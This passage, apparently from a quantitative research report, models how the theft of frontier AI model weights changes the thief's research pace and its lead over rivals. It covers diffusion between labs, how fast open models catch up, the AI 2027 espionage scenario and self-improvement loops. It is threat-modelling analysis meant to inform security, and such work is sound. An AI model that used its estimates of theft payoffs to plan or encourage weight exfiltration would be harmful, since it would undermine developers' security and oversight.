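| No theft | 0 | 4.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 1 percent | 90 | 3.6 years (14%) | 2.1 years (4%) |
| 10 percent | 900 | 2.1 years (50%) | 1.6 years (29%) |
| 50 percent | 4,500 | 0.7 years (83%) | 0.6 years (74%) |

A theft closes most of the gap if the thief has plenty of chips and lacked only a good model to run on them, but little of it if the thief is short of chips. To match the victim, the small laboratory would need 9,900 researcher-equivalents from the stolen model, more than the victim gets from it. A shortage of chips for experiments would hold the thief back further.

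These figures assume the victim has run the model long enough to get most of its benefit. If the thief gets the model as soon as the victim finishes training it, both bursts start together and the gap can widen even though the theft succeeded. For example, a thief with 500 researchers starts 7.6 months behind a victim with 1,000. If the model adds the equivalent of 9,000 researchers for the victim and 900 for the thief, the long-run gap is 1.8 years. Without the theft it would have been 2.7 years, so the thief gained 11 months despite falling further behind.

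The two sides may also grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the electrical capacity of OpenAI's computing fleet roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more computing with the same power, the fleet's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, from roughly 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, but cautions that there is too little evidence for a stable trend.

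Suppose the victim's research labor quadruples each year while the thief's triples. Each year, the ratio of the victim's labor to the thief's rises by a third, and the thief falls about three months further behind. If the theft had doubled the thief's labor, the ratio would return to its pre-theft level in about two and a half years.

### When a larger thief can run more copies

The two-thief example gave both laboratories the same S, which is not very realistic. S depends on how many chips the thief can spare, and laboratories with more researchers tend to have more chips. If every thief could run enough copies to add nine researcher-equivalents for each researcher it already had, m would be 10 for all of them. Both laboratories would gain 2.1 years, so the small one would stay exactly two years behind.

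The value of m therefore depends on the thief's spare computing power per existing researcher. A large laboratory with many chips for its size gains more years from a theft than a small one with few chips for its size. The ratio also changes over time within one company, as at OpenAI, where computing power has grown much faster than staff. A thief on a similar path would get a larger m from a theft next year than from one today, unless it was already using the extra chips to run its own AI researchers, which count in H.

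If the stolen model is capable enough, the thief's earlier research labor has little effect on its eventual progress. On the central estimate of Chan and colleagues, a thief with 1 percent of OpenAI's computing power gains 200,000 researcher-equivalents. A thief that started with 100 researchers would then have 200,100, and one that started with 1,000 would have 201,000. Without the theft, the second thief would have been 2.1 years ahead of the first, but with it, the lead shrinks to a day and a half in the long run.

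Both would be about 4.2 years behind OpenAI if OpenAI ran the same model on all its chips. When copies of one model do almost all the research, the ratio of the thief's research labor to the victim's equals the ratio of their chips. A thief with a tenth as many chips as the victim ends up 2.1 years behind, and one with half as many ends up 7.6 months behind, whatever the size of its research base before the theft.

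### Whether a small thief can use the model

Somebody has to get the stolen model running across many servers, decide what it should work on and recognize which of its results are good. A thief with ten researchers, which has looked ideal so far because its H is so small, may struggle to do this. Economists call this kind of ability absorptive capacity. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use, and argues that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about the field.

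Much of that knowledge is a by-product of a firm's own research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) proposed in *Innovation and Learning* that companies do research partly so that they can learn from competitors and universities. A larger existing research base, H, then makes the stolen labor smaller in proportion but also lets the thief use more of it.

The second effect changes the ranking only if it is strong. In the two-thief example, suppose the large laboratory can use all 900 stolen researcher-equivalents. The small laboratory still has the larger m unless it can use fewer than 100, or one ninth of them. More generally, the smaller thief gains more years unless the usable share of the stolen labor rises more than in proportion to H.

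That could easily happen among the smallest laboratories. If running the model takes 50 specialists, a thief with ten gains nothing, while a thief with exactly 50 can use all 900 and has an m of 19. The smallest laboratory that can run the model then gets the largest proportional gain.

A thief below that threshold might try to reach it by hiring. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that this works quickly, because much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm and people acquire it only by working there. They cite Lee and Allen's finding that new technical staff take considerable time to become integrated. They also describe lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to use new knowledge from it. The firm no longer recognizes which developments matter, and the investment needed to catch up keeps growing.

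*Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel, 2015) describes a similar advantage of backwardness among countries. A country far behind the technological frontier makes a bigger advance each time one of its industries catches up. But in a model by Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes that the paper discusses, the further behind a country is, the more skilled workers it needs to catch up. Countries can then split into two groups, one that keeps pace with the frontier and one that falls further behind. Thieves might split in a similar way, with small but competent laboratories gaining the most years and those without a real AI project gaining almost none.

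Absorptive capacity may matter less for stolen weights than for stolen ideas. Cohen and Levinthal were writing about information, which is useless to a firm that can't understand it. A model can do research for people who don't understand how it works, and can help with the engineering needed to run more copies. Their evidence is also indirect, because they studied whether companies spend more on research when learning from outsiders is harder, not how well companies used what they learned. It seems very plausible that a thief needs some minimum team to run the model, but above that minimum the small thief probably keeps most of its advantage.

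### The theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027

The best-known detailed account of such a theft is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a leading American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The scenario's numbers are the forecasters' guesses, but there are enough of them to estimate S, H and m.

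S depends on DeepCent's chips. At the time of the theft, China's main site has the equivalent of 2 million H100s, and DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's total computing power. Its chips are older and of mixed types, so it takes about a month to get the model running almost as efficiently as OpenBrain does. The scenario gives China about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. *Compute Forecast*, a later work by other forecasters, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 11.5 percent.

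Only a small part of this computing power runs AI researchers. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) puts the share at 6 percent for the leading company, because a larger share would leave too little for experiments. In early 2027, that is enough to run about 300,000 copies at roughly 20 times human speed. With half the computing power and the same share, DeepCent could run about 150,000 copies, equivalent to 3 million researchers if each copy counts as 20 people.

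Such a count would make m enormous, yet research in the scenario speeds up only several-fold. If DeepCent had 1,000 researchers, m would be about 3,000, and even a tripling of its pace would imply a λ of about 0.14, far below the plausible range of 0.5 to 1. The scenario's forecasters attribute the modest speedup to bottlenecks, including limited computing power for experiments and the models' weaker judgment about what to research. S should therefore be much smaller than the number of copies would imply.

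Inferring m from the assumed speeds is easier. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists each side's progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks that side would need without AI to match one week of its algorithmic progress with AI.

| | OpenBrain | DeepCent | OpenBrain's multiplier divided by DeepCent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
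| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

DeepCent's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 4 around the time of the theft, but part of that rise would have happened anyway. Dean puts China about six months behind until the theft, so by April DeepCent's own models would have given it roughly the multiplier OpenBrain had the previous October, a little under 2. The theft itself therefore slightly more than doubles DeepCent's pace. In the equation, the pace is multiplied by m^λ, so m is a little over 2 if λ is 1, and between 4 and 5 if λ is 0.5. S is somewhat larger than H in the first case and three to four times H in the second. H includes the AI researchers that DeepCent was already running.

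With half as many chips as OpenBrain, DeepCent gets almost the same multiplier. This is close to the case in which S is proportional to H. The scenario makes that assumption more directly about an earlier model, Agent-1, which speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50 percent and would speed up China's by nearly as much if China stole it.

In the scenario, the gain from theft also depends on absorptive capacity, the thief's ability to use what it steals. Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but the secrets are of little use because Russia has no notable AI project. DeepCent already has capable researchers, and Agent-2 itself does much of the work of adapting to China's chips. By June 2027, removing all of OpenBrain's human researchers would slow its research by only half. If that is right, a shortage of skilled people would matter less to a thief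 as the models improved, provided it could run them at all.

After the theft, DeepCent falls further behind OpenBrain in algorithmic progress, even though its lag shrinks from about six months to two months in August, because OpenBrain is moving much faster by then. At the December 2026 multiplier of 2, six months of OpenBrain's work amounts to one year of progress at the pace it would manage without AI. In the summer of 2027, with multipliers between 10 and 25, two months amounts to 20 to 50 months of such progress. If the theft is treated as a one-time increase in research labor, the gap cannot grow this way in the long run, because both sides return to their old growth rates.

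The formula for the long-run gap shows roughly how far the scenario has moved from that treatment. In August, DeepCent progresses at about half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. A thief with half the victim's research labor ends up behind by one doubling time of that labor, so a two-month gap requires labor to double every two months, or grow 64-fold a year. OpenBrain's multiplier rises about that fast, increasing fivefold between April and August. The leading company's computing power grows only 3.4-fold a year in Dean's forecast, so most of the increase has to come from AI systems that improve their successors. If research labor only tripled each year, a DeepCent with half of OpenBrain's labor would settle 7.6 months behind.

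## Whether the thief's progress depends on its own research alone

That gap of 7.6 months assumes that DeepCent learns only from its own research. Real laboratories also read papers, study open models and hire people from their rivals, so part of their progress comes from research done elsewhere. A theft multiplies only the thief's own research. If that research accounts for only a small part of the thief's progress, the burst will be much smaller than one would predict from m.

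The idea production function leaves out outside research because it describes a closed economy, in which the same researchers add to the idea stock and draw on it. The whole world fits that description, but a single company also draws on ideas from researchers elsewhere. To use the equation for a company, an analyst has to decide whose research to count in L.

### Isolated, fully shared and one-way research

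Let s be the share of all relevant research that the thief does before the theft. If the total is 1, everyone else does 1 − s. After the theft the thief does m · s, and the total becomes

m · s + (1 − s) = 1 + s(m − 1)

If research labor rises tenfold at a laboratory that did 1 percent of all research, the total rises by only 9 percent. If the laboratory did 30 percent, the total rises to 3.7 times its original level.

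Who benefits depends on who shares research results with whom. In the isolated case, A comes only from the thief's own research, so the earlier formulas apply with the full m. In the fully shared case, everyone, including the thief, publishes all results immediately, so there is a single idea stock. The thief gains no lead because its rivals can use its discoveries as soon as it can. In the one-way case, the thief reads everyone else's results and hides its own, so only the thief benefits from the larger total.

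The next table compares the three cases for a theft that increases the thief's research labor tenfold, when all research labor triples each year. In all three cases, the other laboratories share their results with one another. All figures are for the long run.

| Case | Thief's share (s) | Relevant research multiplied by | Thief's gain over its no-theft path | Position relative to the others, without the theft | With the theft |
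|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 1% | 10 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years behind | 2.1 years behind |
| Isolated | 30% | 10 | 2.1 years | 9 months behind | 16 months ahead |
| Fully shared | 1% | 1.09 | 4 weeks | level | level |
| Fully shared | 30% | 3.7 | 14 months | level | level |
| One-way | 1% | 1.09 | 4 weeks | 3 days ahead | 1 month ahead |
| One-way | 30% | 3.7 | 14 months | 4 months ahead | 18 months ahead |

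The isolated thief gains the most from the theft, but only because it started so far behind. If an isolated laboratory found a way to read everyone else's results, it would multiply its relevant research by 1/s, where s is its share of all research, while a theft multiplies it by m. A laboratory with 1 percent of the research would gain 4.2 years from reading and 2.1 years from a tenfold theft. Stealing gains more than reading when s is above 1/m, which is 10 percent for a tenfold theft.

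In the fully shared case, even the victim benefits, because the thief pays to run the stolen model and then publishes the results. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, analyzes the same ideal case, in which all laboratories work from one frontier and none can get ahead. The laboratories there slow down because being faster no longer wins a commercial prize. A thief would also have less reason to steal a model. But Gan notes that real releases arrive late and laboratories keep some research private.

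Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if all laboratories had the same algorithms, they would still differ, mainly in computing power and data. A thief with few chips would therefore still be able to build less than its rivals, however much it had added to the shared ideas.

### A 15-fold speed-up of 30 percent of progress

Hjalmar Wijk, who does threat modeling at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, made a similar point in an online comment about companies that automate their own research. Wijk imagined a company with 10 percent of the computing power that drives algorithmic progress. It is responsible for perhaps 30 percent of the progress in its own algorithms, and the rest comes from other laboratories, universities and open-source projects. If this company alone automates its research and becomes 15 times as fast, the factor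 of 15 applies to only 30 percent of the relevant progress. Overall progress is then

1 + 0.3 × (15 − 1) = 5.2

times as fast as before.

In this example the company's share of its own progress is three times its share of the computing power. That seems reasonable, because a company can use all of its own results but only some of other people's. An analyst who estimated s from a thief's share of the world's chips might therefore set it too low. With an s of 10 percent, the speed-up would be only 2.4-fold.

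Wijk thought that the leading company would probably lose little in this way, because either it is so far ahead that it already produces most of its own progress, or its rivals are close behind and will automate their research at about the same time. But Wijk added that the effect might make a big difference to a non-frontier laboratory that stole model weights and tried to use them for recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI. If such a laboratory produced 5 percent of its own progress, speeding up its research 15-fold would make its overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

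Wijk's figure of 15 measures the speed of progress, whereas m counts researchers. With λ at 0.5, a laboratory needs 225 times as many researchers to go 15 times as fast. If those researchers duplicate only one another's work, the laboratory's output adds to everyone else's, and overall progress is 5.2 times as fast, as before. If they are just as likely to duplicate outsiders' work, λ applies to the combined total, and overall progress speeds up by a factor of √(1 + 0.3 × 224), or 8.3. Copies of one model probably overlap more with each other than with outsiders, so 5.2 looks like the better guess.

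The victim of a theft still has the model, so rivals may automate their research at the same time as the thief. Suppose the thief did 30 percent of the relevant research, and everyone else then increases theirs tenfold and keeps sharing it. The thief's share falls to 0.3/7.3, or about 4 percent. If the stolen model then increases the thief's own research tenfold, the total rises by only 37 percent, compared with 270 percent if the others' research had not increased. The thief progresses rapidly, but it would have made most of that progress without the theft.

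### What happens when ideas cross borders slowly

Economists face the same question about countries. In the model behind the 2002 accounting of US growth, Jones treats the world as separate economies that share only ideas. This is the fully shared case, in which an idea from any country is immediately available everywhere and L is the sum of all countries' researchers, weighted by their education. A country's growth depends on research in all the countries close enough to the technological frontier to contribute. The size of its own population, whether large like India's or small like Singapore's, has little bearing on its income. An earlier version of the paper, in which ideas spread slowly because each person had to learn them first, had the same long-run result.

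But slow diffusion creates differences between countries. In the model from Eaton and Kortum's *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion*, all countries eventually grow at the same rate, which depends on research everywhere, but a country's productivity ranking depends on how quickly it adopts inventions. In his survey *International Technology Diffusion* (2004), Keller notes that countries converge on the same level of productivity in some economists' models, and only on the same growth rate in others.

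If AI laboratories resemble these countries, a theft can move the thief closer to the frontier but cannot make it advance faster than the frontier for long. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) can help quantify this. In it, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. The model uses two judgments from the AI Futures Project, that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If the follower kept up its old pace, it would need only six. The extra time implies that the follower relies heavily on diffusion, which fades as the gap closes.

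In the main calibration, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. A simpler version with constant research speeds gives 58 percent for a follower eight months behind and 94 percent for one four months behind. Gan derived these percentages from an assumed catch-up time rather than measuring them, but they suggest that s could be about a fifth for a company six months behind the leader.

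Now suppose this follower steals a model. In the constant-speed version, if a is the speed of its own research as a fraction of the leader's speed and d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the follower settles at a lag of

(1 − a) / d months.

If the follower lags by six months and a is 0.2, d must be about 0.13. With λ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in research labor makes the follower's own research 3.16 times as fast, so a rises to 0.63. The follower's total progress is at first 43 percent faster. As it gets closer to the leader, it has less left to copy, so its pace falls back to the leader's and the lag settles at just under three months. The follower would overtake the leader only if its own research were faster than the leader's, which here would take more than 25 times its original labor.

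The stolen model might also speed up diffusion, because it can read papers and rebuild published methods. Doubling the diffusion rate d alone would cut the lag from six months to three, nearly as large a reduction as the tenfold increase in labor would bring. For a thief some way behind the frontier, the best use of the stolen model may therefore be to copy others' methods faster.

Training time limits how much copying can help. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a company that instantly knew how a rival's new model worked would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the rival continued to advance.

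Diffusion also limits how far a weak thief can fall behind. Without it, the thief would keep falling further behind a victim whose research labor grows faster. In Gan's model, with the same d as above, even a follower that did no research of its own would settle at 1/d, or seven and a half months, behind. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about developers with less computing power. If leading companies kept their algorithms private, the others would catch up more slowly, but they would still catch up eventually as long as some progress remained shared.

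The formula 1 + s(m − 1) adds all the laboratories' research together, as if each one found different things, so a thief in the one-way case is always ahead of the others. In Gan's equation, the follower can learn only what the leader already knows and the follower doesn't. Laboratories that build similar models probably discover many of the same methods, so Gan's equation seems more accurate for a thief behind the frontier.

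### How open frontier research is in 2026

In 2017, Bostrom wrote that most leading AI developers were fairly open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and staff and interns carried ideas between companies. By early 2024, after the success of ChatGPT, the top companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*.

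Companies have since become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier laboratories disclose less than before, and its research and development chapter adds that they have stopped reporting their models' parameter counts. In June, The Information (2026) reported that frontier companies were moving to share less of their research. Heath's *The AI frontier is closing* (2026) reports that much of the talk at a meeting of AI researchers in San Francisco was about talent, computing power and data becoming concentrated in a few closed laboratories. The meeting's organizer campaigns for open research, so the discussion there may not have been typical.

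AI researchers still publish a lot of their work. China leads the world in the number of AI publications, and its share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's work on generative AI had more citations than that of the top four academic institutions combined. But citations cover only what a company chose to publish, often years earlier, and don't show what it withheld. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are more competitive than ever, according to the AI Index. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative cites over two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Few of those models can contain frontier research, and the Initiative concedes that public availability does not necessarily mean meaningful openness.

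Ideas also spread from companies that publish nothing. According to Epoch AI, they spread through gossip, researchers who change jobs, and outsiders who reconstruct a method from public clues. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months. Just knowing that something is possible may persuade a rival to work on it. Job changes may be spreading fewer ideas than before, since the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to the AI Index.

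Nobody seems to have measured what share of frontier research becomes public, so s remains a guess. The evidence fits none of the three cases exactly. The isolated case is a fair approximation for a company at the frontier with secretive rivals. A secret government project that reads everything and publishes nothing is closest to the one-way case, though what it reads will be months old. A company that releases its models openly, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning model R1, gives part of its gain away. Epoch AI points out that the largest companies also copy smaller ones and follow the academic literature, so leaks run in both directions. For most plausible thieves, the one-way case with a delay is probably the best starting point, although it overstates how much they can hide.

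More secrecy would make a theft more valuable to the thief. If the one-way thief with 30 percent of the research lost access to half of everyone else's results, it would be set back by almost five months in the long run without a theft. But its own work would make up 46 percent of the research it could still use, so a tenfold theft would gain it 18 months instead of 14. With the stolen model, it would end up only about a month behind where the same theft would have put it without the added secrecy.

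## How long the extra research labor lasts

The thief's 18-month gain, like most of the figures so far, depends on its research labor staying at ten times what it would have been without the theft. This requires that the thief add copies of the stolen model as fast as the rest of its research grows, and that it have no other way of getting an equally good model. If either condition fails, the lead eventually disappears.

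| Type of step | What happens to the added labor | Lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | It grows at the same rate n as the thief's own research | ln(m)/n years |
| Fixed | It stays at S while the thief's own research grows | Rises to a peak, then falls to zero |
| Temporary | It ends when the thief loses the model or could have had an equal one | Falls to zero once the step ends |

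The burst formulas describe a proportional step. The results for the other two come from the same running total of research, x = A^β.

### A fixed number of stolen researchers

Suppose the thief sets aside enough chips to run a fixed number of copies and never adds more. The thief's own research labor starts at H and grows at the rate n, while the stolen labor stays at S. If S is nine times H and the thief's own research labor triples every year, total research labor is ten times the no-theft level on the first day, four times after one year, twice after two years and 1.33 times after three.

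With λ at 1, the effect on the idea stock takes three steps to work out:

1. Research labor is H · e^(nt) + S, so the running total grows by n · x₀ · (e^(nt) + S/H) a year.
2. Adding this up from the day of the theft gives x = x₀ · [e^(nt) + (S/H) · n · t].
3. Without the theft, x would be x₀ · e^(nt). Dividing one by the other gives

(A with theft / A without theft)^β = 1 + (S/H) · n · t · e^(−nt)

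The factor t grows steadily because the stolen researchers add the same amount to the total every year, while e^(−nt) shrinks because the no-theft total grows exponentially. Their product is largest at t = 1/n, regardless of the size of the theft. The ratio of the running totals is then 1 + (S/H)/e, where e is about 2.72. In the example, the ratio peaks at 4.3 after about 11 months.

| Years after the theft | Ratio of running totals | Growth, as a multiple of the old rate | Lead in years | Lead with a proportional step |
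|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.93 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

For the first six months, a fixed increase in research labor does nearly as well as a proportional one. After ten years, the lead from the fixed increase has shrunk to about half a day.

Growth falls below the old rate as soon as the lead peaks, which it never does after a proportional step. At its slowest, about two and a half years after the theft, the thief's software improves almost 40 percent more slowly than it would have without the theft. The thief has already made the discoveries it would otherwise have made in those years, and it no longer has enough extra labor to make up for the harder problems that remain. An outsider might think the laboratory is in trouble, though its software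 is still well ahead of where it would have been without the theft.

The formula is more complicated when λ is below 1, but the pattern is the same. With λ at 0.5, the lead peaks at about 11 months, roughly a year and a half after the theft. This peak is smaller than with λ at 1 because the extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and it comes later because duplication reduces the gain most in the early months, when the stolen labor is largest compared with the thief's own.

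A thief might also add copies, but too slowly to make the lead permanent. If the stolen labor doubles every year while the thief's own research triples, then after about 17 months the lead (with λ back at 1) peaks at 1.6 years. After five years the lead is still 11 months, but it also eventually falls to zero. The lead becomes permanent only if the stolen labor grows at least as fast as the thief's own research.

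A laboratory's research labor grows because it gets more chips, hires more people and runs better models. The stolen model never improves, and only more chips, or software that uses them more efficiently, can provide more copies of it. S would therefore probably grow more slowly than H even if the thief always devoted the same share of its chips to the stolen model, so the proportional step is best read as an upper limit.

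### How a stolen model ages

S is only what the stolen model adds over the best other model the thief could run on the same chips. It shrinks as the alternatives improve and reaches zero once one of them is just as good, even though the stolen copies still do as much work as ever.

Let D be the length of this period in years, and suppose that research labor is m times its no-theft level until then. The proportional formula applies up to the end of the period, when the ratio of the running totals is

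R = 1 + (m^λ − 1) · (1 − e^(−λnD))

From then on, research labor is the same with the theft as without it. Both running totals rise by the same amount each year, so the gap between them stays constant. If the thief's labor is back on its old path, the no-theft total grows at the rate λ · n, and the ratio at a later time t is

1 + (R − 1) · e^(−λn(t − D))

The excess over 1 therefore shrinks at the rate λ · n. The advantage from a stolen idea shrinks in the same way. When the step ends, the thief has ordinary research labor and an idea stock larger than it would otherwise have been, as if it had stolen ideas instead of a model.

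If the period lasts four months, m is 10, λ and β are both 0.5, and research labor would otherwise triple every year, then R is 1 + (2.16 × 0.167), or 1.36. The idea stock is R² times the no-theft level, or 1.85 times, and the lead is ln(1.36)/0.549 years, or 6.7 months. After the period ends, the excess in the running total halves about every 15 months.

The 6.7-month lead is relative to a laboratory that never gets the model. That comparison is right if the thief loses its copy after four months, for instance because the police seize its computers, but not if the period ends because somebody publishes an equally good model. In that case the thief's research labor stays ten times as high, but it would have reached that level without the theft too. The laboratory would have had its own burst of progress four months later, so the thief is only 2.4 months ahead.

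| Years after the step ends | Idea stock, if the thief loses the model | Lead | Idea stock, if an equal model comes out | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.85 times | 6.7 months | 1.85 times | 2.4 months |
| 1 | 1.46 times | 4.1 months | 1.23 times | 1.4 months |
| 2 | 1.26 times | 2.5 months | 1.10 times | 0.8 months |
| 3 | 1.14 times | 1.5 months | 1.05 times | 0.5 months |

The calculation assumes the period ends suddenly. A laboratory whose labor triples every year gains only 44 percent in four months, so a tenfold gap can close in that time only if a much better model arrives all at once. If the alternatives improve in several smaller releases, the advantage shrinks with each one and the lead is shorter.

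### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how long the advantage might last, since anyone with enough chips can run them. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best open model available on each day since January with earlier closed models. They measured the lag from the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, and it averaged four months. When they required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The stricter test probably fits the case of a thief better, because a slightly worse model can still pass the looser one.

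They also found that open models were on average 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 11. This gives a rough check on m. Under Cunningham and colleagues' quality-adjustment formula, an 8-point gain multiplies the effective number of AI researchers on the same chips by between 3.3 and 11. A thief whose research already runs almost entirely on the best open model would get an increase of about that size, so the tenfold example is near the top of the range. A thief that does most of its research with people but has plenty of idle chips could get a far larger increase.

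The most recent lags are somewhat shorter. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the leading open model on December 3 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. But Moonshot had published the weights on November 4, when the lag was 64 days. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on the day of its release would therefore have had an advantage over open models for 64 days, until Kimi's weights came out. Three earlier open flagships were between 71 and 130 days behind at release, while Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1, was 175 days behind.

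Other measures mostly fall in the same range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a lag of four to seven months for hacking skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag at the upper end of that range for a newer open model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a similar lag, about seven months, on a test of furniture assembly.

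None of these tests measures AI research directly, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. On short, narrow tasks, the best open model matched closed models from four months earlier. On simulated attacks that take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. But research also consists of long projects with many steps, so the lag that matters to a thief may be closer to seven months than to four.

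The next table gives the lead at the end of the period for different lags, again for a tenfold step with λ at 0.5.

| Time until an equal open model | Lead over a laboratory that never gets the model | Lead over one that gets it when it comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.8 months | 1.3 months |
| 4 months | 6.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 7 months | 10.2 months | 3.8 months |
| 12 months | 14.2 months | 5.5 months |

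Open models limit how long the extra labor lasts only if the thief has no better model of its own. A laboratory whose private model is stronger than the open ones gains less from a theft, and for a shorter time. Companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI publish some of the leading open models, so for them the lag between open models and the frontier roughly equals their own distance from the frontier.

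### Unreleased models

All these comparisons use models that the public can test. A thief inside a company's network might take an unreleased model, which would extend the advantage by the time the company would have kept that model to itself. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low partly because leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. It also says that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

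How much time this adds is hard to tell. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes an OpenAI model with gold-medal performance in a mathematics competition that the company planned to keep unreleased for months. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic used heavily for its own work and had no plans to release. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released, on the company's own version of the capabilities index, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (吕, 2026, *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*).

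By the formula above, even a 1.5-point difference would raise the number of effective researchers by only 25 to 57 percent, and the margin of error was wide. The difference looked larger on Anthropic's internal test of real research problems, where Model 2 solved 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 solved 50.3 percent.

The gap may have widened since. In November, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had far stronger unreleased models. Many employees reportedly no longer believed the companies could safely release them. If companies keep their best models private for long periods, a stolen copy could stay ahead of every public model for a year or more. But the theft would also be harder if the companies guarded those models more closely.

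### When discoveries add to research labor

Proportional, fixed and temporary steps all assume that the thief's discoveries do not add to its research labor. A thief that used each improvement to run more copies on the same chips would break that assumption. Research labor would then follow Ord's formula L = C · A, with C for computing power, and the idea production function would become

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1−β+λ)

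The growth rate of A is then δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). With computing power constant, growth slows as A rises if r is below 1, stays the same if r is exactly 1, and speeds up if r is above 1. In the last case, the burst does not fade as long as these conditions hold. Chan and colleagues calculate that with r between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

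Research is not yet fully automated, so Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop in another way. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each point on the capabilities index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent, assuming that r is 1 and that doubling A adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain is 9 percent per point, based on Anthropic's engineers reporting a fourfold improvement during 16 points of progress. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but METR has since found that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

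A loop below the threshold can still make the one-time treatment inaccurate. Suppose a 1 percent increase in A raises research labor by q percent. The effective fishing-out parameter is then β − λ · q, and the long-run multiple becomes m^(r/(1 − q · r)). At 9 percent a point, q is a little under 0.6. With r at 1, a tenfold step would eventually multiply the idea stock by roughly 200 instead of 10. The thief's lead in years would not change, provided its discoveries would have added to its labor in the same way without the theft. The lead is still ln(m)/n, but n now counts only labor growth from other sources, such as hiring and buying chips.

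Discoveries can also increase research labor by bringing in money to pay for it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. A thief that sold services based on its improved software and spent the income on chips would do the same on a small scale. This loop is slower, since the thief has to find customers and wait for chips.

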